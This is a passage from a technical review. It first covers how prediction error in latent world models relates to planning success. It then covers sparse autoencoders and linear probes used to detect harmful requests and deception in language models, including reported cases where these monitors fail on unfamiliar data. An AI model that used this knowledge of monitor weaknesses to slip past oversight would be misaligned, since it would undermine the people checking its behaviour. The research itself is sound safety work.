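| 3, 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 | Wrong |
| −2.4, −2.6 | 9 | 0.36 | 9.36 | Wrong |

The last row combines the errors of the first two. Correcting only the shared error changes its values to 0.6 and 0.4, which removes 96 percent of the error but leaves the choice wrong. Correcting only the action-relative error changes them to −3 and −2, which removes 4 percent of the error and makes the choice right.

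Shared error can reverse the order of the actions, as in the third row, or make the right action look better by an even wider margin, as in the first. It changes the difference in cost between actions i and j by 2(p̄ − z̄)·(pᵢ − pⱼ), so its effect depends on its direction as well as its size. With vectors of many numbers, a shared error at right angles to all the differences between predictions doesn't change the order, however large it is.

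### When a low error is enough

If the prediction error is small enough, the planner's choice can't be much worse than the best one. Lin and Zhao show that a prediction with squared error ε changes a cost C by at most ε + 2√(εC). In the example, the true costs are 4 and 1. If each prediction is off by 0.2 (ε = 0.04), the two costs can change by at most 0.84 and 0.44. Together these are less than the true difference of 3, so the planner still picks the option with the lower true cost. If each prediction is off by 0.6 (ε = 0.36), the limits add up to 4.32, which is more than 3, so the bound no longer guarantees the right choice.

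Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, prove a more general result for the family of models to which LeWorldModel belongs. They define regret as the loss in the probability of reaching the goal, compared with the best possible plan. For a plan of T steps,

regret ≤ 2Tc√R,

where R is the pretraining risk (the expected training loss, less a constant) and c depends on how often the various states occur. The theorem assumes that each action has a single possible outcome in each state. It also uses a loss with its own term against collapse, so the collapsed model above isn't a counterexample.

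This theorem is the best argument for using prediction error as a guide, but it is limited. R is the risk for the action the model predicts worst, which can be high even when the average over recorded actions is low. The bound also loosens as plans get longer, so keeping it constant for a plan four times as long requires one sixteenth of the risk. Since regret can't exceed 1, a bound above 1 is uninformative. The theorem shows that a nearly perfect model will produce good plans, but it can't be used to determine which of two imperfect models will plan better.

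### Which part of the error matters in practice

Min and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks. In PushT, the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. TwoRoom has two rooms joined by a door, Reacher is a jointed arm, and Cube requires moving a block in three dimensions. They compared four existing world models: PLDM, which learns its encoder from the recordings; PreJEPA and DINO-WM, which predict the features of a frozen image encoder; and DreamerV3, which keeps a running memory of past observations.

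A simulator can return to exactly the same state, so the team could run many plans from one starting point and compare each real outcome with the prediction. They used 256 new starting points per task and, for each one, 300 candidate plans from the last round of LeWorldModel's planner. They then used the true outcomes to correct the predictions in two ways. One correction replaced the average prediction with the true average, and the other replaced the predicted differences between actions with the true differences. For each version, they measured the rank correlation between the candidates' costs and their real distances from the goal, and how good the 30 lowest-cost candidates really were.

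Shared error was larger than action-relative error in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and task. In six of those 14, correcting the action-relative error gave better results on both measures than correcting the shared error, even though it left more error uncorrected. These six were PreJEPA on PushT, TwoRoom and Reacher, DINO-WM on Reacher, and DreamerV3 on PushT and TwoRoom. The confidence intervals are adjusted for all 80 comparisons in the experiment. Correcting the shared error was not clearly better on either measure in any of the 16 combinations.

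The most striking case is DINO-WM on Reacher, in an earlier run with 64 starts. Correcting the shared part of the error removed 92 percent of it but only raised the rank correlation from 0.633 to 0.635. Correcting the other 8 percent raised the correlation to 0.836.

These figures have two limitations. First, one correction supplies a single true average, while the other supplies the true relative outcomes of all 300 candidates, so the comparison shows which errors affect the choice but not which would be easier to reduce. Second, the share of each error depends on the candidates. In a separate test with four different action sequences per start, the action-relative part was larger in 15 of 16 combinations. Plans from the last round of a search have probably become similar to one another, which leaves less room for action-relative error.

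Min and colleagues also examined the error in the action-relative part. Let g be the size of the predicted differences relative to the true ones, and c the cosine similarity between the two. The squared error, divided by the squared size of the true differences, is 1 + g² − 2gc. Suppose a model gets the directions mostly wrong, with c = 0.3. Its error is 1.4 if the predicted differences are full size (g = 1), but only 0.91 if it shrinks them all to g = 0.3. Training on squared error therefore rewards such a model for predicting that actions make little difference. On PushT, further training reduced g from 0.71 to 0.25 at 20 steps ahead, with no clear improvement in direction.

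### Where the ranking goes wrong

A second test separates bad predictions from a bad measure of distance. For each candidate plan, Min and colleagues computed the cost from the predicted endpoint, then computed it again by carrying out the plan and encoding the final image. The second cost contains no prediction error. If only the second cost ranks the candidates well, the prediction is at fault. If both rank them badly, the problem is the representation or the way the planner measures distance within it. The table gives the average rank correlation between cost and real distance from the goal for LeWorldModel, over 64 starts per task.

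| Task | Cost from predicted endpoint | Cost from encoded real endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.464 | 0.975 |
| PushT | 0.193 | 0.631 |
| TwoRoom | 0.060 | 0.300 |
| Cube | 0.020 | 0.033 |

On Reacher, the representation ranks outcomes almost perfectly when it encodes real endpoints, but the correlation falls by about half with predicted endpoints. On Cube, the correlation for real endpoints was between −0.052 and 0.033 in all five kinds of model, so a better predictor would not help with this cost function. The block's position may be missing from the representation, which would be an information gap, or it may be there in a form that squared distance doesn't pick up. This test can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

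These correlations also depend on which candidate plans are compared. LeWorldModel's planner still succeeded in 64 percent of Cube episodes, so the predicted cost may be more useful in early rounds, when the plans differ more. Lin and Zhao ran a similar test on PushT with 63 candidates per start and found a correlation of 0.85 between LeWorldModel's predicted cost and the real cost, compared with 0.19 here. Given this gap, a rank correlation means little without a description of how the candidates were generated.

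### From better rankings to better plans

Min and colleagues got a different result in a separate experiment with LeWorldModel. After each correction, they averaged the actions of the 30 best candidates and carried out the resulting plan. Correcting the shared part of the error gave better results than correcting the action-relative part on PushT and Reacher, with no clear difference on TwoRoom and Cube. Averaging didn't create this advantage, because correcting the shared part also tended to give better individual candidates on PushT and Reacher. The two experiments used different models, candidates and scoring methods, and nobody has determined which difference explains the results. We therefore can't conclude that action-relative error is always the part to correct.

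There is also no good evidence yet that training on this part improves planning. The team trained LeWorldModel's predictor further with six losses on each task, three times each, for 72 runs in all. They then tested three of the losses with the full planner, which replans from the new situation after each plan. On Reacher, one loss designed to capture the effects of actions reduced the action-relative error by 8.4 percent compared with ordinary further training, while planning success changed by −2.3 percentage points, with an interval from −8.1 to 3.5. None of the specialised losses had a clear effect on success on any task. Replanning may let an agent recover from a poor choice, which would make success less sensitive to the ranking, but the intervals are also wide enough to hide a gain of a few points.

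### Accuracy and distance in TwoRoom

Prediction and planning conflict more sharply in TwoRoom. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (Singh, 2026) rebuilt LeWorldModel for this task, at a cost of about six dollars per training run, and compared three checkpoints: the one released by the model's developers, and two of Singh's own, from before and after fixing several mistakes, such as giving the predictor only one of every five actions. One-step error is divided by the error from assuming that nothing moves, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement on that assumption.

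| Checkpoint | One-step error | Goal 25 frames ahead, 50 steps allowed | Goal 100 ahead, 50 steps | Goal 100 ahead, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, before correction | 0.829 | 78% | 54% | 80% |
| Released | 0.410 | 84% | 12% | 14% |
| Singh's, corrected | 0.116 | 94% | 20% | 26% |
| Random actions | – | 18% | 0% | 2% |

Checkpoints that predict more accurately also plan better for nearby goals. For distant goals, the least accurate checkpoint plans far better than the two more accurate ones, although its prediction error is seven times that of the most accurate. With a limit of 50 steps, those two ended up slightly farther from the goal, on average, than an agent taking random actions. Tripling the limit made little difference because they were mostly overshooting the goal rather than running out of time.

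The difference in success is too large to be chance in these 50 episodes, but the experiment doesn't show that accuracy itself is harmful. The least accurate checkpoint takes one image at a time while the others take three, and their training differed in other ways. Singh also trained each version with a single random seed and tested only this environment. A result from one checkpoint may not hold for another. In a carefully matched test from the same work, one checkpoint reached goals in the same room 39 percentage points more often than goals in the other room. With the corrected checkpoint, the difference was −6 points and could have been chance.

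The choice of goal affected success as much as the choice of model. With the released checkpoint and the same 50 starting points, success was 84 percent when the goal was the agent's position 25 frames later in the recording, but 8 percent when the goal was the target that the recorded agent had been heading for. The second test allowed 150 steps instead of 50, which should have made it easier, but its goals were about three times as far away on average. The two tasks therefore differ greatly in difficulty, though a paper could report either result as "success on TwoRoom". The developers' paper and their published code specify different goals and step limits, and only the settings in the code produce a success rate close to the published figure of about 87 percent.

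The prediction error in Singh's work was also unreliable. One layer of the network used stored averages during evaluation, and these lagged behind the changing weights. The measured validation loss for the corrected checkpoint was 4.60, but the true figure was about 0.015. Saving the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have selected the one whose stored averages were most up to date, which was not necessarily the best model.

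### A better measure of distance

A follow-up paper, *The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026), argues that the planner's distance measure caused the long-range failures. The corrected checkpoint's rollouts were still accurate 75 environment steps ahead, three times the planner's range, where their error was only 19 percent of the error from assuming that nothing moves.

The distance between vectors was a different matter. For places less than 20 units apart, it averaged 15.9. It rose to 20.0 for places 60 to 80 units apart, stayed near 20.6 up to 150 units and then dropped slightly. A planner far from its goal therefore gets almost no signal about which way to go, and can lower its cost by moving away. Across four checkpoints, the ones whose vector distances best matched real distances also did best on distant goals:

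| Checkpoint | Rank correlation of vector distance with real distance | Goals reached, 100 frames ahead, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Singh's, before correction | 0.872 | 80% |
| An earlier run by Singh | 0.846 | 66% |
| Singh's, corrected | 0.445 | 26% |
| Released | 0.423 | 14% |

The follow-up also claims that long-range success falls as prediction accuracy rises. Its figures don't quite support that, since the corrected checkpoint both predicts and plans better than the released one.

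A linear readout could recover the agent's position from the representation with an average error of 1.7 units, so the problem was the fixed formula that the planner used to compare vectors. Singh therefore left the encoder and predictor unchanged and tried two replacements for the formula. The first uses the linear readout to estimate positions and measures the distance between them. The second is a small network that learns from pairs of recorded images how many steps apart they were, and it needs no information about positions.

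| Checkpoint | Original distance | Estimated positions | Learned number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's, corrected | 26% | 88% | 98% |
| Released | 14% | 70% | 34% |

These figures are again for goals 100 frames ahead with 150 steps allowed. They are the strongest evidence for the explanation, because only the cost changed. For the corrected checkpoint, the learned cost worked best even though it matched straight-line distance less closely than the estimated positions did. Planning requires an estimate of how long the trip will take, and straight-line distance ignores the wall. Between places the same straight-line distance apart, the learned cost was 24 percent higher when the wall lay between them, while the original cost was 4 percent lower.

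The learned cost did much worse with the released checkpoint than with the corrected one. Singh first trained it on encodings of real images, but the planner applies it to predicted vectors, which differ more from real encodings in the released checkpoint. With that checkpoint, the learned cost's error was 74 percent higher on predicted vectors than on real ones, compared with 3 percent for the corrected checkpoint. Training on both kinds of vector reduced the 74 percent to 11 percent, and the table's 34 percent was measured after this change. Prediction accuracy therefore matters again when the cost depends on it.

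The explanation fits the TwoRoom row in Min and colleagues' endpoint test, where even real endpoints gave a correlation of only 0.300. Prediction errors lowered it further, to 0.060, so distance may not be the only problem. Singh also suggests that under a sound cost the most accurate predictor becomes the best long-range planner, but that comparison uses the new cost for the corrected checkpoint and the old cost for the least accurate one. Singh's results also come from one environment and one seed per checkpoint.

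### Training for longer rollouts

Other remedies change the training. They start from the fact that errors grow during a rollout, at a rate that depends on the predictor. Zhao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Latent Space*, use a standard bound. If each step adds an error of at most ε, and the predictor stretches the difference between two inputs by a factor of at most L, then the error after h steps is at most

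ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lʰ⁻¹).

With a one-step error of ε = 0.01 and L = 0.9, the bound is 0.04 after 5 steps and 0.09 after 20. With L = 1.2, it is 0.07 after 5 steps but 1.87 after 20. Two models with the same one-step error can therefore be about equally accurate at short range but differ greatly at long range.

One response is to train the model on its own rollouts. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, did this for the chaotic Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. Their model includes a decoder, which turns vectors back into observations. Such decoders normally learn from vectors close to real observations, but then must decode vectors from deep inside a rollout. Shah and Shrestha added the decoder's errors on rollouts to the training loss. The forecast error then stayed within a set limit for 6.97 time units instead of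 3.87, with no extra parameters. The gain is in forecasting, and their tests on control tasks are only preliminary.

Zhao and colleagues combine training on rollouts with two separate representations. The low-level one predicts the effects of individual actions, while the high-level one predicts the effects of longer stretches of action and so needs fewer steps to cover the same distance. The planner first finds a route in the high-level representation as a series of intermediate goals. It then searches for actions that reach them, and uses the low-level representation for the final approach. Zhao and colleagues separate the representations because small movements matter for control but can dominate comparisons between distant places.

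Over five tasks, the system averaged 84.4 percent success with goals 50 steps away, compared with 59.1 percent for LeWorldModel. With goals 100 steps away, it averaged 69.5 percent, compared with 38.6 percent. The best competing method for each task averaged 75.9 percent at 50 steps and 61.4 percent at 100. Distant goals remain hard on some tasks, such as PushT, where the success rate was 41 percent. The system changes the representation, the training and the planner together, so these averages don't show which change helped most.

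Lin and Zhao keep LeWorldModel's planner and distance measure but change how the model is trained. Their method runs the predictor a second time on its own predictions and uses the error from the second pass to correct the first. It also relaxes the penalty against collapse when the vectors are already well spread out. Success rose from 83.7 to 97.0 percent on PushT and from 83.7 to 96.3 percent on TwoRoom, with gains of two to five points on three other tasks. Each figure averages six sets of 50 episodes but comes from one trained model, so the smaller gains could disappear with another training run. The episodes allowed only 50 steps, which makes this weaker evidence about distant goals.

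Experiments on PushT show why even rolled-out error needs to be checked against planning success. With the second pass alone, one-step error was almost the same as LeWorldModel's, at 1.32 against 1.35 thousandths. After each model had fed five predictions back to itself, the errors were 25.1 and 37.3 thousandths, and planning success was 92.3 and 83.7 percent, so rolled-out error reflected a difference that one-step error did not. But in another variant, where the second pass could no longer correct the first, loss on short stretches of recording kept falling between epochs 10 and 50 while error five steps ahead rose. At the end of training, this variant's rolled-out error was 31.8 thousandths, lower than LeWorldModel's, yet it reached the goal in only 52.7 percent of episodes. The comparison of errors is rough because the two encoders differ.

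## Sparse autoencoders: reconstruction error and detecting harmful requests

The planners in the previous section could use a vector without anyone knowing what its numbers meant, but the meaning matters to someone who monitors a language model. As the model processes a text, each layer computes a vector of activations for every token. A single number in such a vector often responds to several unrelated concepts, so people can't interpret the activations directly. Researchers use a sparse autoencoder to convert each vector into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and hope that each number will stand for one concept. They have usually judged sparse autoencoders by how accurately they rebuild the activations from that list. Since 2025, several teams have tested whether good reconstruction also helps with practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests.

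### How a sparse autoencoder works

Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, that a model represents more concepts than its vectors have dimensions. Under this hypothesis, each concept has its own direction and only a few concepts are active at a time, so an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a large set. The autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

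Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, describe the basic design. An encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of feature values h, and a decoder turns h into a reconstruction x̂:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

The W's are matrices of learned weights, the b's are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of h is a feature, and the matching column of W_D is that feature's direction. For an x of 2,304 numbers, h may have more than 70,000. Training minimizes

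L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second term, a constant λ times the sum of the feature values, keeps most features at zero.

The second term also removes faint signals. Suppose a feature's direction has length 1 and is at right angles to all the others. If x contains an amount c of that direction, the loss is lowest at h = c − λ/2, or at h = 0 if c is less than λ/2. With λ = 1, an amount of 3 becomes 2.5 and an amount of 0.4 becomes 0. The loss doesn't depend on what a signal means, so a faint sign of harmful intent disappears like any other faint signal. Several newer designs limit the number of active features instead of penalizing the sum of their activations, but they still keep whichever features reduce squared error the most.

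To label a feature, researchers show a language model some passages in which the feature is active and ask for a short description.

Safety researchers hoped that labelled features might reveal things nobody had thought to look for, such as signs of deception, and might also make detectors more robust. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in the activations, including ones that match the labels only by coincidence in the training data. A probe limited to a few meaningful features has fewer chances to pick up such coincidences, so it should do better on unfamiliar data.

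Most work on sparse autoencoders has tried to improve reconstruction for a given number of active features. One common score is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. Another is how well the language model still predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the original activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such scores can't guarantee meaningful features. An autoencoder with unlimited features could give every activation vector its own feature. It would then reconstruct each vector perfectly with one active feature, but we would learn nothing about the model.

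### Google DeepMind's test

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to Gemma 2 9B, an open language model. The label depended only on the request, not on whether the model would refuse it. They used 4,046 examples for training and 1,014 similar ones for validation. The out-of-distribution test used another 3,850 examples from other collections. The data included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that looked harmful, and the disguises in the out-of-distribution test did not appear in the training data.

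| Readout | AUROC on familiar data | AUROC on out-of-distribution data |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, raw activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Best single feature | Much lower, even on the training set | Below the linear probe |
| About 20 features | Nearly perfect | Clearly below the linear probe |
| Linear probe, reconstruction | 0.002 lower than with raw activations | 0.048 lower |
| The same, autoencoder trained further on chats | 0.002 lower | 0.039 lower |

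Probes on about 20 features did about as well as the baseline on familiar data but worse on unfamiliar data. The team had expected them to do slightly worse on familiar data and better on unfamiliar data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of the gap on unfamiliar data.

Smith and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The autoencoder may also have missed some of the relevant directions or learned distorted versions of them. Finally, accidental patterns in the data may have features as clean as those for the real signal, in which case a short list of features would not protect against them.

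The comparison may understate the usefulness of the features for two reasons. First, the linear probe was so close to perfect that no method could have beaten it by a noticeable margin. Second, the team had used the features to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples, and the linear probe might have done worse without that cleaning.

The results still contributed to the team's decision to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues say that this test alone would not have been enough, but that other groups had reached similar results on probing, removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

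### What the reconstruction leaves out

A probe with 20 features may fail because 20 are too few, which would be an accessibility gap, or because of the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The probe on the reconstruction separates these two causes. The reconstruction combines all the active features into a vector of the original size, and the probe can use all of it, so its lower score must come from reconstruction error rather than a shortage of features.

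Using the reconstruction instead of raw activations lowered the probe's AUROC by 0.048. Given pairs of one harmful and one harmless request, the probe ranked about one pair in a thousand wrong with raw activations and about one in twenty wrong with the reconstruction. On familiar data, AUROC differed by only 0.002, so an ordinary test would have missed nearly all of the drop.

Smith and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder discards relevant information. That is the most natural reading, but a probe trained on familiar requests might have learned a direction that the reconstruction distorts, even though another direction would still work on new requests. An evaluator can check this by training a second probe on examples from the new data.

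*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) made that check on a related problem, without a sparse autoencoder. A linear probe trained to detect deception in role-playing scenarios had an AUROC of 0.706 on dishonest reports about insider trading. A probe trained on the insider-trading data reached 0.936, although it could use only the 100 directions with the most variance in the role-playing data. Those directions contained the information needed to detect the dishonest reports, but the first probe had relied on the wrong part of it. DeepMind's reconstruction may have had the same problem, in addition to a real loss of information.

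A good reconstruction can damage a readout. In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) proves that two reconstructions can have the same squared error and the same number of active features while each preserves a readout that the other distorts. In the simplest case, with two coordinates, one reconstruction gets the first coordinate wrong and the other gets the second wrong by the same amount, so their squared errors are equal but they suit different tasks.

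Deshpande also calculates the cost of leaving out a whole direction. If the direction has total variance s in the data, omitting it adds s to the squared error. Its cost to linear readouts, averaged over all possible targets, is

(s / (s + r))²,

where r is the strength of the penalty that keeps the readout's weights small. With r = 1, directions with s = 100 and s = 4 have costs of 0.98 and 0.64. By squared error the first is 25 times as important, but for the average readout it is only about one and a half times as important. If the task that depends on the second direction has a weight of 1.6 and the other has a weight of 1, it is better to keep the second. This is a milder version of the codes for a and b in the first section.

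Adding a penalty for damaged readouts to the training loss gave modest gains. On GPT-2 small, an early language model, it reduced the average distortion of linear readouts by 10.6 to 11.4 percent in three pairs of runs, with almost the same reconstruction error. It didn't help every readout. In the one pair of autoencoders that Deshpande trained on another model, probes limited to a few features didn't improve.

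### 113 tasks and stronger competitors

DeepMind's result could have been specific to harmful intent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used 113 yes-or-no tasks, from recognizing front-page headlines to judging whether one statement follows from another. It compared feature probes with five methods that use raw activations: logistic regression (a linear probe), logistic regression on the activations' main directions, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees, and small neural networks. The feature probes used the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes.

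The team expected features to help most where a good probe is hard to learn, so they made the tasks harder in four ways:

- Scarce data: between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
- Unbalanced classes: between 5 and 95 percent of examples in the positive class.
- Noisy labels: up to half of the training labels flipped at random.
- Shifted data: eight tasks with altered test examples, such as sentences translated into another language.

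To measure the practical benefit of feature probes, the researchers simulated a user who tries several methods, keeps the one with the best AUROC on validation data and applies it to test data. If feature probes are useful, adding them to the options should raise the test score. With plenty of balanced data, the simulated user chose a feature probe in 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. With scarce or unbalanced data, adding feature probes made no meaningful difference. When labels are wrong or the test data have shifted, validation data are misleading, so the researchers instead compared a feature probe directly with logistic regression, which did better on average.

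A feature's description can fit the examples it was based on and still be broader than what the feature detects. One feature described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. On French translations of those sentences, the AUROC fell to 0.64 because the feature did not respond to the French phrase at all.

A team at Anthropic had earlier found that features had a slight advantage in detecting misuse of biology. Its probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had first used only the value at the last token. When they applied the Anthropic method to 60 of their tasks, the share the feature probe won rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent.

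But the feature probe could now use the whole text, while its competitors still used only the last token. Anthropic's baseline had used the highest value of each raw activation across the text, which works poorly because individual activations have no particular meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues built a better competitor, which learns how much weight to give each token and then applies a linear probe to the weighted average. When they added this method to the comparison, the feature probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent.

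Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels, the paper's lead authors, describe other early successes that disappeared in the same way. When they compared the best test scores, features seemed to do better on some tasks with noisy labels. But when they had to choose a method from validation scores, as a real user would, they could not reliably pick the better one. Their account is more persuasive because they had wanted sparse autoencoders to succeed.

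Their study also provides direct evidence against using reconstruction error as a guide to probing performance. Across eight designs from 2023 and 2024, newer autoencoders generally reconstructed activations better, but any improvement in probing was too small to distinguish from chance.

The result has held up reasonably well. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) repeated a similar test on eight text-classification datasets, and features from a standard autoencoder never beat raw activations. A slower method, which searches for the best sparse code separately for each input, had a very small advantage over raw activations (92.38 percent against 92.21) on test data from the same sources as the training data. *GateWatch* (November 2026) still described feature probes as giving no consistent advantage.

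### High scores from partly random features

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the features that autoencoders find are real. Nobody knows the true features in a language model, so the test used artificial activations built from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 feature directions from a set of 3,200. The autoencoders had the correct number of features and the correct target for how many should be active.

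Some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real text. All four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, which allows exactly k active features for each input, recovered 43 percent. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent and the other three almost none, so low recovery is not inevitable. But autoencoders with the same reconstruction score can differ greatly in the features they find.

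This bias toward common features is a serious problem for detecting rare kinds of harmful request. Reconstruction error is an average over the training text, so a feature that appears once in a hundred thousand tokens hardly affects it.

Korznikov and colleagues then used activations from real language models to compare trained autoencoders with versions that had partly random features. In the version below, training could adjust each feature's direction but had to keep its cosine similarity with its random starting direction at 0.8 or above. The interpretability score measures how well a language model can predict from a feature's description which passages activate that feature. Sparse probing tests how well the best single feature identifies a concept. Causal editing tests whether changing features can make the model place Paris in Japan while it still treats French as the language of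 Paris.

| Score | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A feature can keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction and still have a similarity of 0.6 to another direction that training selects. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so these features could still learn a good deal.

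Autoencoders with completely fixed random directions are a cleaner test. Their explained variance fell to 0.58 and their causal editing scores to between 0.57 and 0.62, so training clearly matters for both. In sparse probing, though, an autoencoder with fixed directions scored 0.70, the same as its trained counterpart. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, one is likely to match a given concept by chance.

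Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores rather than of sparse autoencoders. If a new design clearly beat the random versions, that would be better evidence that it had learned something.

Another experiment found that autoencoders with similar scores can learn different features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders trained on less data with versions trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction and sparse probing scores were already close to those of the full-data versions. But in one design, only 2 percent of the features closely matched those of the full-data version. That share rose to 29 percent with 50 million tokens. Lack of data may not explain all of the mismatch, since other researchers have found that even autoencoders trained on the same data can share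 only about 30 percent of their features.

### When the task score is the bad proxy

Researchers dissatisfied with reconstruction error built SAEBench, a set of eight tests that has become the standard way to compare sparse autoencoders. Karvonen and colleagues ran it on more than 200 autoencoders and found that the designs that reconstructed activations best often did not do best on the other tests. The Matryoshka design, which learns general and specific features together in nested groups, reconstructed activations slightly less well but did best on five of the eight tests over the usual range of sparsity.

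Spurious correlation removal, one of those five tests, starts with a deliberately biased probe, such as one that has learned to use gender to guess a person's profession. The evaluator sets the features most closely linked to gender to zero and measures how much of the bias disappears. In targeted probe perturbation, another of the five, the evaluator removes the features linked to one class, and the score is higher if this harms the probe for that class more than the probes for other classes. Both tests look much closer to practical use than squared error does.

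*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, May 2026) audited six of the tests in SAEBench, a benchmark Chanin had helped to develop. Chanin first ran each test five times on the same autoencoder with different random seeds. The last column gives the smallest difference between two single runs that would be reliable at the 95 percent level.

| Test | Average score | Variation between runs | Smallest reliable difference |
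|---|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Original probing test, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 500 features | 0.351 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

In the last row, the difference needed is almost as large as the score itself. The table also helps interpret the comparison with random features above. In the original probing test, which Korznikov and colleagues used, a difference of 0.03 is within the noise of a single comparison, so the trained autoencoder's lead there may be due to chance. Its equally large lead in interpretability is probably real. These judgments are rough because the noise estimates come from a different autoencoder.

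Chanin found that with 500 features removed, the scores for spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both fell as training went on, which would make an untrained autoencoder look better than a trained one. This is a worse problem than noise, which can be reduced by repeating a test. At the standard setting of 10 features, the score for spurious correlation removal still fell during training for two of four autoencoders.

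Chanin also used artificial activations with known features, which allowed the comparison to include an autoencoder that was perfect by construction. Spurious correlation removal ranked it below 11 of 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 features removed, the score correlated at −0.64 with how closely an autoencoder's features matched the true ones. For targeted probe perturbation at its standard setting, the correlation was almost zero.

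These results weaken the case for Matryoshka autoencoders because the two tests that failed the audit were among the five they led. Their lead on the other three is still evidence in their favor.

The most reliable test was the probing test with 113 datasets, which SAEBench adopted from Kantamneni and colleagues after its original release. SAEBench's original probing test has only five datasets. Even the larger test had trouble distinguishing similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each, and when the probes used 16 features, a different variant scored best in each round of training.

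A task-based score is therefore not automatically trustworthy. Squared error at least improves during training and varies little between runs. Anyone who replaces it with a task score needs to check that the new score ranks a perfect representation above ordinary ones and a trained representation above an untrained one.

DeepMind's harmful-intent test is also a proxy for a monitor in daily use, and other tests of linear probes have had less favorable results. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) held out entire datasets of malicious prompts in turn, and classifiers on raw activations reached a weighted accuracy of only about 82 percent. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes for harmful requests flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. A threshold set on one dataset also failed to carry over to another,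 a problem that AUROC can't detect. Linear probes beat features in DeepMind's comparison, but that result doesn't show they are ready to block requests on their own. Even when a probe flags harmful intent, the right response may be to help, ask a question or refuse.

### Where features have helped

The strongest argument for sparse autoencoders is that they can find things nobody has labelled. At DeepMind, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless examples responded to question marks, because the harmless examples included questions and the harmful ones were all instructions. A linear probe could have learned this difference and scored well for the wrong reason. Smith and colleagues aren't sure they would have noticed it with linear probes alone.

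Kantamneni and colleagues made similar discoveries. One feature led them to ungrammatical sentences that a well-known dataset labels as grammatical. Another showed that, in one collection, AI-written text tended to end with a full stop and human text with a space. They later found both problems with ordinary logistic regression, by inspecting its most confident predictions and those that disagreed with the dataset labels. Features were still quicker to use, because they already had labels and browsing tools. A linear probe also gives only one direction to inspect, so it could miss a problem that ranks second or third.

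The strongest positive evidence comes from using features to explore collections of documents. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran documents through a language model and recorded each feature's highest value in each document. They then compared two collections by finding the features whose frequencies differed most. As a baseline, a language model read the documents and proposed differences. The feature method found larger differences, which a separate model confirmed, while the baseline used two to eight times as many tokens.

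They also hid 10 documents with unusual combinations, such as Croatian text full of emojis, among 990 ordinary ones. The feature method recovered the planted combinations, while the language model found them in only some orderings of the documents. These are fairly strong baselines. A linear probe isn't among them because it needs labels for whatever it is meant to detect.

Features have also beaten raw activations at one task with a clear right answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) used features to match mathematical statements across formal proof languages. Features scored 0.034 to 0.303 higher than raw activations, depending on the pair of languages, and also beat a comparison of the text itself. But on ordinary code across seven programming languages, features scored between 0.058 lower and 0.007 higher than raw activations, and simple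 text comparison beat features every time.

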